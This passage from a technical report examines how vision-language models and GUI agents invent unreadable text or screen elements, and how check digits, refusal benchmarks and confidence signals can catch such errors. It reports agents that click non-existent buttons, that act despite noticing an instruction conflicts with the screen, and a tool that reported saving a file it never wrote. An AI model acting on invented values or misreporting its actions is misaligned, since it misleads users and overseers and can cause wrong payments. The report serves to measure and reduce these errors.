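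None of these results shows that a model invented text, because a wrong answer might come from a misread digit, a guess or an arithmetic mistake, and the benchmark scores them all the same. The prompt also told models to output only the answer, often with a hint about its form, such as a dollar sign followed by a whole number. These instructions gave a model no way to report that it couldn't read a total.

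The researchers even excluded the most relevant kind of damage. In a trial of 18 kinds, pixelation lowered accuracy the most, but they dropped it because it made characters unrecognisable and the questions practically unsolvable. For a test of confabulation, those are the images to keep. (KIE-HVQA and Blur-OCR, which come up later with the training methods, do score how models handle unreadable text.)

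Correct answers are also ambiguous, because the model may not have used the image. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly without any image. Many of these were maths problems whose text included all the necessary numbers, but Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model had seen others in training.

Singh (2026), in *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, tested ten systems on the script used for Hindi and Sanskrit. The first test used 100 Hindi sentences in 40-pixel type, shown clean or with blur, noise or reduced resolution. The second used 300 scans of words and short phrases from old printed Sanskrit texts. Singh scored both with chrF++, which measures how many short runs of characters and words two texts share, on a scale of 0 to 100.

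On clean sentences, all ten systems scored between 91 and 98. On the real scans, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86, GPT-5.5 and the traditional program EasyOCR both about 58, and DeepSeek-OCR only 10. Old print could explain the drop, but so could the differences in language and length between the scans and the sentences.

The most dramatic errors were repetition loops. On blurred sentences, DeepSeek-OCR had a median CER of 1.5%, the best of any system, but a mean of 74% because it fell into a loop on two of the 100 images. One output was 71.6 times as long as the correct text. The model invented this text in a loose sense, but nobody would mistake the output for a faithful copy, and software can catch it by checking the length.

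Singh's results therefore mostly show lower accuracy and runaway output. They don't show how often a system replaced an unreadable word with a plausible one. The blurred sentences couldn't test this well because they were evidently still legible. Qwen3-VL-8B got only 1.6% of their characters wrong.

Singh also trained a small language model to correct EasyOCR's output without seeing the image. On low-resolution sentences, the corrections raised the chrF++ score from 93.2 to 94.1 but also raised the CER from 3.1% to 4.5%. Such a corrector can make a transcription more plausible, but it can't check a doubtful character against the page.

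On clean sentences, EasyOCR, a traditional program, made 69 errors in numerals, while the three VLMs in the comparison made between 3 and 7. Some of EasyOCR's errors only replaced a Devanagari digit with the Latin digit of the same value. Still, VLMs are not inherently bad at digits. Numbers are risky because one wrong digit can make a number useless, and the other digits usually don't reveal the mistake.

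### The odds for a long number

If a system reads each character correctly with probability a, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all n characters right is

P(whole string correct) = aⁿ

| String | 99% accuracy per character | 99.9% accuracy per character |
|---|---|---|
| 10-digit account number | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 16-digit card number | 85.1% | 98.4% |
| 34-character cryptocurrency address | 71.1% | 96.7% |

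A system with a CER of 1% would do very well in most of the comparisons above, but it would get more than one in four of these addresses wrong. To get 99% of them right, it would need 99.97% accuracy per character, or about one error in 3,400 characters. The same arithmetic applies to a software agent that copies an address from a screen.

Real errors cluster because a smudge usually covers several neighbouring digits. Suppose a system reads 99 ten-digit numbers perfectly and gets every digit of the hundredth wrong. Its accuracy is 99% per character and 99% per number. If errors were independent, the same character accuracy would leave only about 90% of the numbers correct. The character error rate doesn't determine how many whole strings are correct, so anyone who depends on identifiers should measure that directly.

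### What a check digit catches

Many identifiers end in a check digit, calculated from the other digits so that software can detect mistakes. Payment cards use Luhn's formula. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. Take 4026358178:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
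| Digit | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Value added | 8 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The total is 50, so the number is valid. If a system misreads the 3 as an 8, that digit adds 7 instead of 6 and the total becomes 51, so the check fails. Luhn's formula catches every error in a single digit, because no two digits add the same value in the same position. It also catches any swap of two neighbouring digits except between 09 and 90.

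Two errors can cancel out. If the system also reads the 6 as a 5, the total returns to 50, and 4025858178 passes. With independent errors and 99% accuracy per digit, about 9.6% of ten-digit numbers would contain an error, but nearly all of those would contain only one. Roughly 1 number in 2,000 would be wrong and still pass.

The check is much weaker against invented digits. Suppose the last four digits are illegible and the model makes them up. Of the 10,000 possible endings, 1,000 pass and only one is right. An invented ending therefore has a 10% chance of passing, and one that passes is still wrong 99.9% of the time.

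Retrying makes this worse. If the software rejects each invalid number and asks the model again, and the model makes a fresh guess each time, a wrong number has about a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts. A model could also calculate the final digit to fit its guesses, especially if the prompt asks for a valid number, and then every invented number would pass. The formula also can't catch a genuine number copied from elsewhere on the page.

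A check digit is more useful if the model marks what it can't read. If it returns 40263?8178, the other digits add up to 45 under the check-digit formula, so the missing one must be 5. With two digits missing, ten combinations remain, and a customer database may show which is right. If the model guesses instead, its output doesn't show which digits were doubtful, so the software can't use the formula to restore them.

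Longer checks are harder to pass by chance. The older type of Bitcoin address contains a 32-bit checksum, so a random error has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. The clerk's invoice number from the first section has no check digit, so the clerk would have to check it against the supplier's name, the amount and the purchase order.

### The scanners that swapped digits

Plausible substitution doesn't require a language model. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, David Kriesel describes a case from July 2013 that began when a scanner changed numbers on a construction plan. The scan labelled one room 14 square meters, although it was much larger than the room next to it, labelled 22. OCR was switched off, so the scanner should have produced only a picture of the page.

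In another scan, a 65 in a table of costs had become an 85. The false 8 was as sharp as the digits around it, and someone noticed the error only because the numbers should have been in ascending order.

The cause was image compression. To save space, the scanner cut the page into small pieces and grouped those that looked alike. It then stored one piece from each group and used it in place of the others. If it grouped a small 6 with an 8 and stored the 8, it printed an 8 in both places. The image format, JBIG2, also allows a scanner to store the differences between the pieces, which would have preserved the 6, but Xerox's machines apparently skipped that step.

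Xerox had known about part of the problem. Its manuals warned that the highest-compression setting, labelled "normal" on the machines, could substitute characters. On 7 August, the company assured customers that this wouldn't happen at the factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced the error with Xerox's recommended compression setting. On 11 August, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin acknowledged in *Update on Scanning Issue* that a software bug could cause substitutions even at the factory and highest-quality settings. He maintained that it mainly affected "stress documents", such as those with small or barely legible print. Kriesel objects that some of the altered characters had been small but perfectly readable.

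By then the bug was eight years old, and Kriesel estimates that it affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Rescanning a page didn't reliably reveal the errors, because one of the machines Kriesel tried made the same substitutions every time.

Before the patch, raising the quality setting greatly reduced the substitutions but left some characters unreadable. In *Possible workaround for character substitutions in xerox machines*, Kriesel considered this an improvement because a user who sees an unreadable character knows to scan the page again.

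The Xerox errors came from confusing similar shapes rather than predicting likely words, so they are closer to misreading than to confabulation. They are harder to trace, however, because the wrong digit is in the image itself. A VLM that reads 85 from the altered table has read the pixels correctly, and its answer would match the scan. Finding the error requires the paper original, which shows 65.

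According to the PDF Association, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) banned this kind of compression from 16 March 2015, in rules that bind federal agencies. The ban also covers the variant that stores the differences. The 2017 version of the guideline (BSI, 2017) is for organisations that destroy the paper after scanning it, so they have no original to check a doubtful digit against.

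### Calling a VLM only when a specialised reader is unsure

One way to limit invention is to use a VLM only where a simpler system struggles. Auza Banegas, Calvimontes Vera and colleagues (2026), in *BLPR*, built such a system for Bolivian licence plates, which have three or four digits followed by three letters. Software finds the plate in a photo and, if necessary, corrects its angle and lighting. A specialised reader then locates each character and gives it a confidence score. The system calls a small VLM, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, in either of two cases:

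- the reader found fewer than six characters
- lowest confidence / highest confidence < 0.15

The researchers compared this arrangement with its parts on 470 plates. Precision is the share of returned characters that were right, recall is the share of the plate's characters that the system returned correctly, and F1 combines the two.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
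| Specialised reader only | 0.927 | 0.713 | 0.806 | 34 ms |
| VLM on every plate | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.884 | 1,067 ms |
| VLM only when the reader is unsure | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 402 ms |

The combination had the highest F1 and took well under half as long as running the VLM on every plate. It called the VLM for about a third of the plates (29.4% and 34.9% both appear in the paper). Most of the benefit came from plates photographed at a steep angle, where F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.88.

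The specialised reader mostly erred by missing characters, as its high precision and low recall show. On plates seen from the front, adding the VLM raised recall from 0.853 to 0.883 but lowered precision from 0.934 to 0.900, leaving F1 unchanged. In effect, the system replaced some missing characters with wrong ones. F1 weights these errors equally, but a missing character often leaves a plate recognisably incomplete, while a wrong one may produce another driver's plate number.

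The rule for calling the VLM also has gaps. If the reader misses the first digit of 4821KPD, it returns 821KPD, which has six characters and fits the Bolivian format. The second condition compares characters only with each other, so a plate on which every character has the same low confidence doesn't trigger it.

When the system calls the VLM, it prompts the model for only the letters and digits on the plate, with no option to mark one as unreadable. In the published algorithm, the VLM's answer then replaces the specialised reader's result without a further check. The final character accuracy is about 90%. If errors were independent, only about 46% of seven-character plates would be entirely right. The errors probably cluster, so the true share may be higher.

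A safer version would let the VLM mark individual characters as unreadable and flag a plate for review if the VLM contradicted a character the specialised reader had read with high confidence. One unreadable digit leaves ten possible plates, which an operator can check against the make and colour of the car in the photo.

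## Software agents that misread the screen or act on missing elements

When a VLM misreads a licence plate, an operator may notice before anyone acts on the number. There is less time to catch a mistake by a GUI agent, a model that operates software through its graphical interface by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It can misread an account number and enter it in a payment form within seconds. Even without misreading any text, it can click where it expects a button that isn't there.

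### One step of an agent

Suppose the accounts clerk asks an agent to pay the invoice from the first section, which is open on a 4K monitor. The agent works in a loop:

1. A program takes a screenshot and shrinks it to a size the model accepts.
2. The model reads the screenshot, together with the clerk's instruction and a history of earlier steps.
3. The model chooses an action and an element, such as clicking the "Pay" button.
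4. It gives the button's position as coordinates. This is GUI grounding, which means finding the screen position of the element that an instruction names.
5. The program converts the coordinates to the real screen and clicks there.
6. The program takes a new screenshot, and the loop starts again.

In short:

next action = model(instruction, current screenshot, history)

The conversion in the fifth step enlarges errors on large screens. If the program has shrunk the screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 2,576, it must multiply every coordinate by 1.49, so a 10-pixel error in the model's copy becomes about 15 pixels on the monitor.

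A misplaced click often shows up in the next screenshot, because the expected menu doesn't open. A misread number usually doesn't.

### How a misread number enters the history

Suppose the invoice number INV-2026-03952 is too small to read after the screenshot is shrunk, and the agent types INV-2026-04817 into the payment form. The form displays the invented number in larger type, so the model can read it easily in the next screenshot. That number also matches the agent's history of what it typed, and the invoice with the correct number may no longer be on the screen. As with the altered Xerox scans, the model can read the image correctly and still get the wrong number, because the error is already in the image.

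*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that relies on its history in this way while shopping. It notes that an item is used and costs $209.00, compares the price with one it recorded earlier, and decides to add the item to the cart. If it had misread the earlier price, it could have made the wrong decision without any further mistakes. The agent also reviews its reasoning at each step and checks that its action matches. This check can catch a click that contradicts the plan, but it would probably miss an invented price because the plan and the action both depend on it. Reviewing the same small screenshot won't recover lost digits either.

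Developers can limit the damage by recording where each identifier came from, so that the agent can return to the invoice before submitting the form. The agent still has to use the record, though. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, both the screen and the agent's history showed that it had already entered three digits of a PIN, but the agent decided that it still had to enter the third.

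### Eight types of error

Jin and colleagues collected failures by existing agents, mostly on phones, and sorted them into eight types. Four concern perception and four concern reasoning.

| Type | What the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Screenshot state | The state of the whole screen, such as whether a page is still loading |
| Element existence | It reports an element that isn't there |
| Element attribute | What an existing element looks like, what it does or how to operate it |
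| Element relation | Where elements are, or how they relate to each other |
| Instruction | It ignores the step it was told to take |
| Context | It contradicts its history, its own reasoning or the list of allowed actions |
| Logic | It draws a conclusion that doesn't follow |
| Fact | It relies on false outside knowledge |

In one example of an existence error, the agent had to return to the previous screen, which it could have done with the phone's own back command. Instead, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a back arrow in an empty area at the bottom left and tried to click it. Many apps do have a back arrow, so the model seems to have supplied a likely button, much as other models supply a likely word.

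An attribute error involves a control that exists. One agent, asked to adjust the tint of a photo, tapped the most prominent button instead of moving a slider. Jin and colleagues also count overlooked elements as attribute errors, on the theory that the agent saw the element but failed to recognise it.

Only existence errors clearly match this report's definition of confabulation. The taxonomy has no separate category for misread text, so it can't be used to measure how often agents miscopy identifiers.

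To measure how often agents hallucinate, the researchers used other VLMs as judges, after testing the judges on examples that experts had labelled. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the type of error correctly 81% of the time and was right 90% of the time about whether there was a hallucination at all. The judges then assessed three agents before and after a short course of extra training. These are the rates according to Gemini, alongside accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of GUI grounding:

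| Agent | Hallucination rate, before | After | ScreenSpot-Pro, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% | 25.0% | 22.6% | 31.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% | 21.3% | 38.5% | 43.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% | 21.7% | 43.8% | 48.8% |

The hallucination rates are far higher than a user should expect, because the researchers chose queries that agents tend to get wrong. The rates also include all eight types of hallucination, including ignored instructions. They sometimes varied widely between judges. For the original GUI-Owl, the rate was 54% with Gemini as the judge and 39% with Seed-1.8. After the training, however, the rates for all three agents were between 21% and 26% with every judge, so the improvement doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

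### Clicks near the target and clicks on something else

A simpler classification looks only at where the agent clicks. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, scattered icons over Windows wallpapers and asked two small models to find one of them. They sorted the answers into four types:

- correct: the point is inside the target's box
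- biased: the point is outside the box but within a set distance of it
- misleading: the point is within that distance of a different icon
- confusion: the point isn't near any icon

Many errors were near misses, and few fell into the last group. On ScreenSpot, an earlier grounding test, one of the models hit the target 75.9% of the time and came within a relative distance of 0.05 another 8.6% of the time. If that distance is a fraction of the screen's width, it allows an error of up to 192 pixels on a 4K monitor, enough to hit a different button.

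The sorting rule can also make a serious error look minor. It checks the distance to the target first, so a click squarely on a neighbouring icon counts as biased if the target is close enough. On a crowded toolbar, clicking "Delete" instead of "Save" could count as biased.

Tao and colleagues found a possible warning sign of errors in the probabilities a model assigns to coordinate digits. When a model correctly gives 6 as the main digit of a coordinate, 5 and 7 are usually the next most likely digits, since they refer to nearby places. This pattern often broke down in misleading and confusion errors. Their Peak Sharpness Score measures the pattern by combining the strength of the top digit with how steadily the scores change around it. However, the target was always on the screen in their icon test, so the test shows how models mislocate icons but not whether they notice a missing one.

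### Why better grounding doesn't prove less invention

ScreenSpot-Pro has the same limitation. Its 1,581 tasks use high-resolution screenshots of professional software, and a model scores a point if the position it gives falls inside the target's box. In *MEGA-GUI*, Kwak, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a grounding system with a check for impossible instructions, but they switched the check off for this benchmark because every target exists. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalize a model for always clicking somewhere. A higher score may simply mean that the model finds small things better. For instance, zooming in before choosing a point added 28 percentage points to the accuracy of the model that Kwak and colleagues used.

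Jin and colleagues' training shows that grounding and hallucination can move separately. They used 9,000 examples in two stages. In the first, they fine-tuned the agents on sample answers that describe the screen, relate it to the task, choose an action and then review it. In the second, the agents produced their own answers and earned points for following this format and for taking the right action:

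| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Wrong type of action | 0 |
| Click in the wrong place | 1 |
| Click in the right place | 2 |
| Typing the wrong text | 1 |
| Typing the right text | 1.5 |

This scheme does not check whether the description of the screen is true. An agent can invent a label and still earn full points if it clicks in the right place. The penalty for typing the wrong invoice number is only half the penalty for misplacing a click, although the wrong number may do far more harm.

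The researchers repeated the training with parts left out. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the results were:

| Training | Hallucination rate | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 22.6% |
| Fine-tuning without the structured reasoning | 39.2% | 17.3% |
| Fine-tuning with it | 29.3% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuning with it, then learning from points | 25.0% | 31.3% |

Fine-tuning nearly halved the hallucination rate but made grounding worse. Learning from points then raised grounding by 13 percentage points and lowered the hallucination rate by only 4 percentage points. Most of the fall in hallucinations therefore came before grounding improved. The image encoder was frozen during fine-tuning, so that earlier fall can't have come from the encoder picking up finer detail.

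### Instructions that name a missing element

A direct way to test whether a model invents screen elements is to ask it to locate something that isn't there. OSWorld-G, a set of 564 tasks on ordinary desktop interfaces, includes 54 that a model should refuse. Kwak and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.9% of these when it had to either refuse or give a position in a single answer, and that several models built to operate software refused none.

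Their own system first asks Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a separate request, whether the screen has a suitable place to carry out the instruction. They compared several versions of this check, counting both the impossible instructions it caught and the possible ones it wrongly refused:

| Version of the check | Caught, of 54 impossible | Wrongly refused, of 510 possible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 68.5% | 6.3% |
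| Reasoning first | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| Reasoning first, image enlarged 2 times | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning first, image enlarged 3 times | 74.1% | 6.9% |
| Reasoning first, with rules that favour approval | 68.5% | 3.3% |

Kwak and colleagues chose the last version so that the agent would rarely reject a valid request. Compared with the version that caught the most impossible instructions, it missed about five more of them and avoided about ten wrong refusals. The right choice depends on how often users ask for missing elements. If 1 in 100 instructions refers to a missing element, then out of 10,000 instructions the chosen version would catch about 69 of the 100 impossible ones and wrongly refuse 327 others. The version that caught the most would catch 78 and wrongly refuse 525. With either version, most refusals would be mistakes, so the agent would do better to ask the user than to give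 up.

The plain yes-or-no version caught as many impossible instructions as the version the researchers chose, although they attribute the results to making the model think before it acts. Asking about feasibility separately seems to have brought most of the gain over 38.9%, but that figure comes from an earlier paper whose set-up may have differed. The reasoning and rules mainly helped reduce wrong refusals.

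With the same prompt, doubling the image's size also cut wrong refusals from about 50 to 27, even though enlarging an image adds no new detail. Some of the elements the model had marked as missing were probably too small for it to find.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *VenusBench-GD*, with 900 refusal items. They took instructions that matched a screenshot and changed a detail, such as asking for a blue circular icon in the upper right corner when it was in the upper left. They prompted models to return the coordinates [-1, -1] if the task was infeasible.

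| Model | Basic grounding | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 79.1% | 25.6% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | 83.1% | 51.3% |
| Holo1.5-72B | 85.2% | 0.0% |

Holo1.5-72B, a model specialised in operating software, was the best of all the models at finding elements that existed, but it never refused when the element was missing. Twelve other specialised models also scored zero on refusals. This may partly reflect training that left them able to answer only with a position, since Zhou and colleagues counted only refusals given in the prescribed form. Even so, an agent built on such a model would still click when the element was missing.

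A model that always refused by returning [-1, -1] would get a refusal score of 100%, so these scores are most informative for models that also did well at basic grounding. GPT-4o refused 43% of the impossible items but found few of the elements that did exist, and the published scores don't show how often it wrongly refused when the element was present.

### Agents that notice a problem and click anyway

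Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested how newer models choose an action when they can also end the task. They use "conflict-aware termination" to mean stopping when an instruction can't be right. They took phone tasks from existing datasets and had VLMs rewrite some of the instructions to conflict with the screen, such as a request to click the red button when all the buttons are blue. Other instructions contradicted themselves. People checked the results. The test set has 1,800 instructions that can be carried out, 874 that conflict with the screen and 822 that contradict themselves.

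This table shows how often models correctly stopped when the instruction conflicted with the screen. The models were prompted to check for conflicts before acting. Steering is explained below.

| Model | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 48.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 42.2% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.4% | 36.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.2% | 42.2% | 71.2% |
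| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 2.0% | 4.0% | 66.6% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 now have successors, so these scores don't describe the best agents of late 2026. They do show how much a prompt can matter, since the prompt raised GPT-5's score by 47 points without lowering its 76.2% success rate on instructions that could be carried out. For the other models in the table, that rate fell by at most 2.5 points.

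Without the prompt, GPT-5 took the type of action that the original instruction called for in 74% of these cases. In most of the rest, it did something else instead of stopping. Some of those actions may have been reasonable, since an agent that can't see a red button might scroll down to look for one, but anything except stopping counts as a failure in the test.

Sometimes an agent mentioned the conflict in its reasoning and then clicked anyway. Steering addresses this by changing the model's internal calculations. Huang and colleagues compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for matching pairs of possible and impossible instructions, and found a direction in which they tended to differ. When an instruction's activations point far enough in that direction, the software adds a second set of numbers that makes stopping more likely:

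new activations = old activations + strength × stopping direction

The intervention has to be selective. Applying it to every instruction reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's success on possible tasks from 70.8% to 46.2%. The selective version reduced success by 1 to 3.4 points for the three models in the table, compared with no intervention.

The prompt barely changed UI-Venus's behavior, but steering changed it a lot. The model's activations apparently contained a usable sign of the conflict, even though its ordinary answers didn't reflect it. Part of that sign could be the wording of the rewritten instructions, since the researchers calibrated and tested steering on instructions made in the same way. Steering also worked on VenusBench-GD, where it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 19% to 73%. But the researchers used a different benchmark to check whether steering hurt performance on feasible tasks,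 even though VenusBench-GD has more than 5,000 of them.

The 19% is also far below the 64% that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen3-VL-8B on the same task. Different prompts probably explain much of the gap, since Zhou and colleagues told the model how to refuse. Refusal scores therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

Agents do worse when the problem appears partway through a task. In a small trial, Qwen3-VL-8B was given 50 instructions whose target was missing, which it could discover only after several steps. It handled 2% of them correctly on its own, 12% with the prompt, and 36% with both the prompt and steering.

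These tests are a poor measure of how accurately agents copy identifiers. Huang and colleagues score typed text by its similarity to the reference, so an invoice number with one wrong digit might count as correct, depending on the threshold.

### When the tools are at fault

A wrong click can have causes other than the model misreading the screen. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, studied the programs that take the screenshots, carry out the actions and report the results. The researchers confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents. Of these, 88 arose in observing the screen, 104 in planning, 82 in carrying out actions and 61 in reporting results.

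Shao and colleagues attribute all 335 failures to missing checks or other faults in the tools, so the 88 aren't a count of model errors. The researchers confirmed 99 defects from user reports, then looked for the same mistakes in the other agents and counted every case they could reproduce, so the totals don't show how often users run into each problem.

Some failures involve both a model and a tool. AppAgent, which operates phones, numbers the elements it detects and asks the model to choose one. In one case, the model chose element 70 when there were only 66, and the program tried to tap it without checking the number. The program reported an error, but if the model had wrongly chosen element 60, the program would have tapped it without reporting one.

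In other cases, the model can read its input correctly and still be wrong about the screen. An agent called cua reported that a keypress had succeeded before the screen finished updating, so the next screenshot showed the old state. Clevrr-Computer always gave its model a screen size of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so on a 4K monitor a click meant for the centre could land a quarter of the way across and down the screen. In UI-TARS-desktop, the agent's transparent status window covered the "Send" button and received the click, so the message was not sent.

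Tools can also corrupt text. Clevrr-Computer dropped spaces when it typed quickly, and pywinassistant expanded a short search query into irrelevant text. The model may therefore have produced the correct text even when a form contains an error.

To find the cause, a developer needs four records from each step: the image the model received, its reply, the action the program took and the screen at that moment.

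| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The image has no back arrow, but the reply mentions one | The model invented an element |
| The image shows a clear 3, but the reply has an 8 | The model misread a character |
| The number is illegible in the image but clear on the screen | The image was shrunk too far, and the model guessed |
| The image doesn't match the screen at the moment of the click | The screenshot was out of date |
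| The reply is right, but the program typed or clicked something else | The tool changed the action |

Of the 335 failures, 119 produced wrong behaviour without stopping the agent, so waiting for an error message isn't enough. One web agent, gemini-browser, reported saving a file when it had written nothing. A program can catch that by checking whether the file exists, but there is no such check when a payment form accepts the wrong invoice number.

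## Detecting from the model's own signals that it could not read

The best time to catch an invented invoice number is before an agent types it. Software can look for a warning in four signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number a model gives when asked how sure it is | Any model | Often stays high however bad the image is |
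| Token probabilities | How much probability the model gave to the text it returned | An open model, or a service that reports them | High for likely words that aren't on the page |
| Agreement | How closely repeated answers match | Any model, at several times the cost | Repeated answers can share an error |
| Probe | A small classifier's estimate, from the model's internal activations, of whether the answer is right | An open model, plus marked answers for training | Less accurate on unfamiliar material |

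Researchers often judge such a signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and so does a model that always reports the same confidence.

### Stated confidence

Borszukovszki and colleagues added noise, blur or JPEG compression to photos at five strengths. They asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus open-ended questions about the photos and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. On the easier questions, every model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy at every strength. For example, GPT-4 Vision correctly said that a sheep had a tag on its ear, with 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise, it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

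They measured the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose as image damage increased, most clearly on the harder questions. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE, but it also refused to answer questions about blurred images more often than the other two models. The calculation excluded refusals, so declining the hardest images lowers a model's ECE. Refusals can't fully explain GPT-4 Vision's result, though, because it also did best on noisy versions of the easier photos, where all three models refused about equally often.

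These models are now old, and newer ones vary, as the earlier comparison of Claude and Gemini on details lost from photos showed.

### Token probabilities

An open model's token probabilities can signal a possible error even when its stated confidence does not. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two signals by asking Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM to identify the dish in 100 food photos from four options. Ferdous repeated the test with six kinds of image damage at three strengths. Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout. SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of five trial runs, even with the best of three prompts.

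These are Qwen's results at the strongest level of four kinds of damage:

| Damage | Right answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking and re-enlarging | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The first three rows each include only 7 to 13 wrong answers, but the gap is large. In SmolVLM, token probabilities were a weaker and less consistent signal.

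Both signals failed in severe low light. Qwen's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points compared with undamaged photos, but its average token probability fell by less than 6. Ferdous therefore recommends checking the image before the model sees it. For small print, a developer could calculate the height of the capital letters in the image the model will receive and compare it with the smallest height the model can read.

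Food photos are also an easy test of shrinking, since a dish is still recognisable at a size too small for any writing to be legible. With text, detecting invented characters depends heavily on how software combines the model's probabilities. Suppose a model returns INV-2026-04817, one token per character, with a probability of 0.99 for each of the ten characters it can read and 0.12 for each of the four it invents. The ordinary average is 0.74, and the geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities and takes the 14th root, is 0.54. A program with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the number using either average, but would reject it using the lowest single probability, 0.12.

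*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested confidence signals on 267 fields, such as tax numbers and dates, that GPT-4o had extracted from real invoices. About 27% of the fields were wrong. The average token probability had an AUROC of 0.71 and the model's stated confidence 0.69. Every field, including the wrong ones, passed a threshold of 0.5 on both signals. Averaging may explain part of this poor result. A classifier trained on fuller statistics, including the lowest token probability, reached an AUROC of 0.88.

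Forcing a reply into a fixed format can also hide the model's uncertainty. If the format allows only digits, the software discards whatever probability the model gave to "illegible" and rescales the rest. *Native Association* (2026) describes a system for reading players' shirt numbers that avoids this by running the finished output through the model again without the restriction, which adds about 10% to generation time.

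In long answers, a low token probability may only mean that the model could have worded a sentence differently. *HalLoc* (2025) reports that token probabilities identified invented content well in short answers, but that only 32% of the flagged tokens in longer ones were invented. Transcription has one correct wording, so alternative wordings should be less of a problem there. In a small test on scanned research pages, *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) found that most errors in GPT transcripts were in the few stretches where the probabilities were most spread out.

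Token probabilities are least useful for detecting rewriting, because the model can be confident in the wrong word. In the earlier example of a model that gives the pixels too little weight, the model favored "problem" over the printed "prbolem" by 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that similar errors can differ in how much they depend on the image.

### Agreement between repeated answers

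If a model isn't sure, several answers to the same question may differ. For prose, a common measure is semantic entropy. Software groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread:

entropy = −(sum over groups of p × log p)

Here p is the share of answers that fall in a given group. "The bridge is in Kyoto" and "It's a bridge in Kyoto, Japan" go in the same group, so a difference in wording doesn't count as doubt.

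This is the wrong kind of tolerance for OCR. A program that compares meanings treats two invoice numbers that differ in one digit as similar, but they belong to different invoices. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, give the example of a speed limit of 50 misread as 60. They compare answers by the share of matching characters instead. That is still lenient with long strings, since two 14-character invoice numbers that differ in one digit match by 93%. Comparing each position separately is safer. If five readings agree on INV-2026-0 but disagree on the four digits that follow, the software can mark only those four as unreadable.

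Reading an image repeatedly doesn't help if the software always picks the most probable token, because every reading will be the same. With random sampling, two readings would match on four invented digits only about once in 10,000 tries if every digit were nearly equally likely. But if a blurred 3 leads the model to give 8 a probability of 90%, five readings will all contain the 8 about 59% of the time. Comparing readings should therefore catch invented numbers more reliably than confident misreadings or rewritten words. In Kumar's invoice test, agreement between five readings had an AUROC of 0.74, slightly better than the average token probability, but it took five times as much computation.

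Different models are less likely to share an error. For instance, they invented different words for the illegible patch in the Uruguayan archive. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between models to sort 1,000 PDF pages by transcription quality. Comparing Qwen2-VL-7B's transcription with another model's gave an F1 score of 51, while asking Qwen2-VL-7B to judge the transcription directly gave 36. With GPT-4o, comparison was better overall, but direct judgement was better at recognising nearly perfect pages (72 against 57).

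The second reader can also be a traditional OCR program. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) combines a VLM's stated confidence with a check that the value appears in separate OCR output. A value missing from that output is a strong warning when the print is clear, but when the print is tiny, it may only mean that the OCR program couldn't read the number either.

### What reasoning does to the signals

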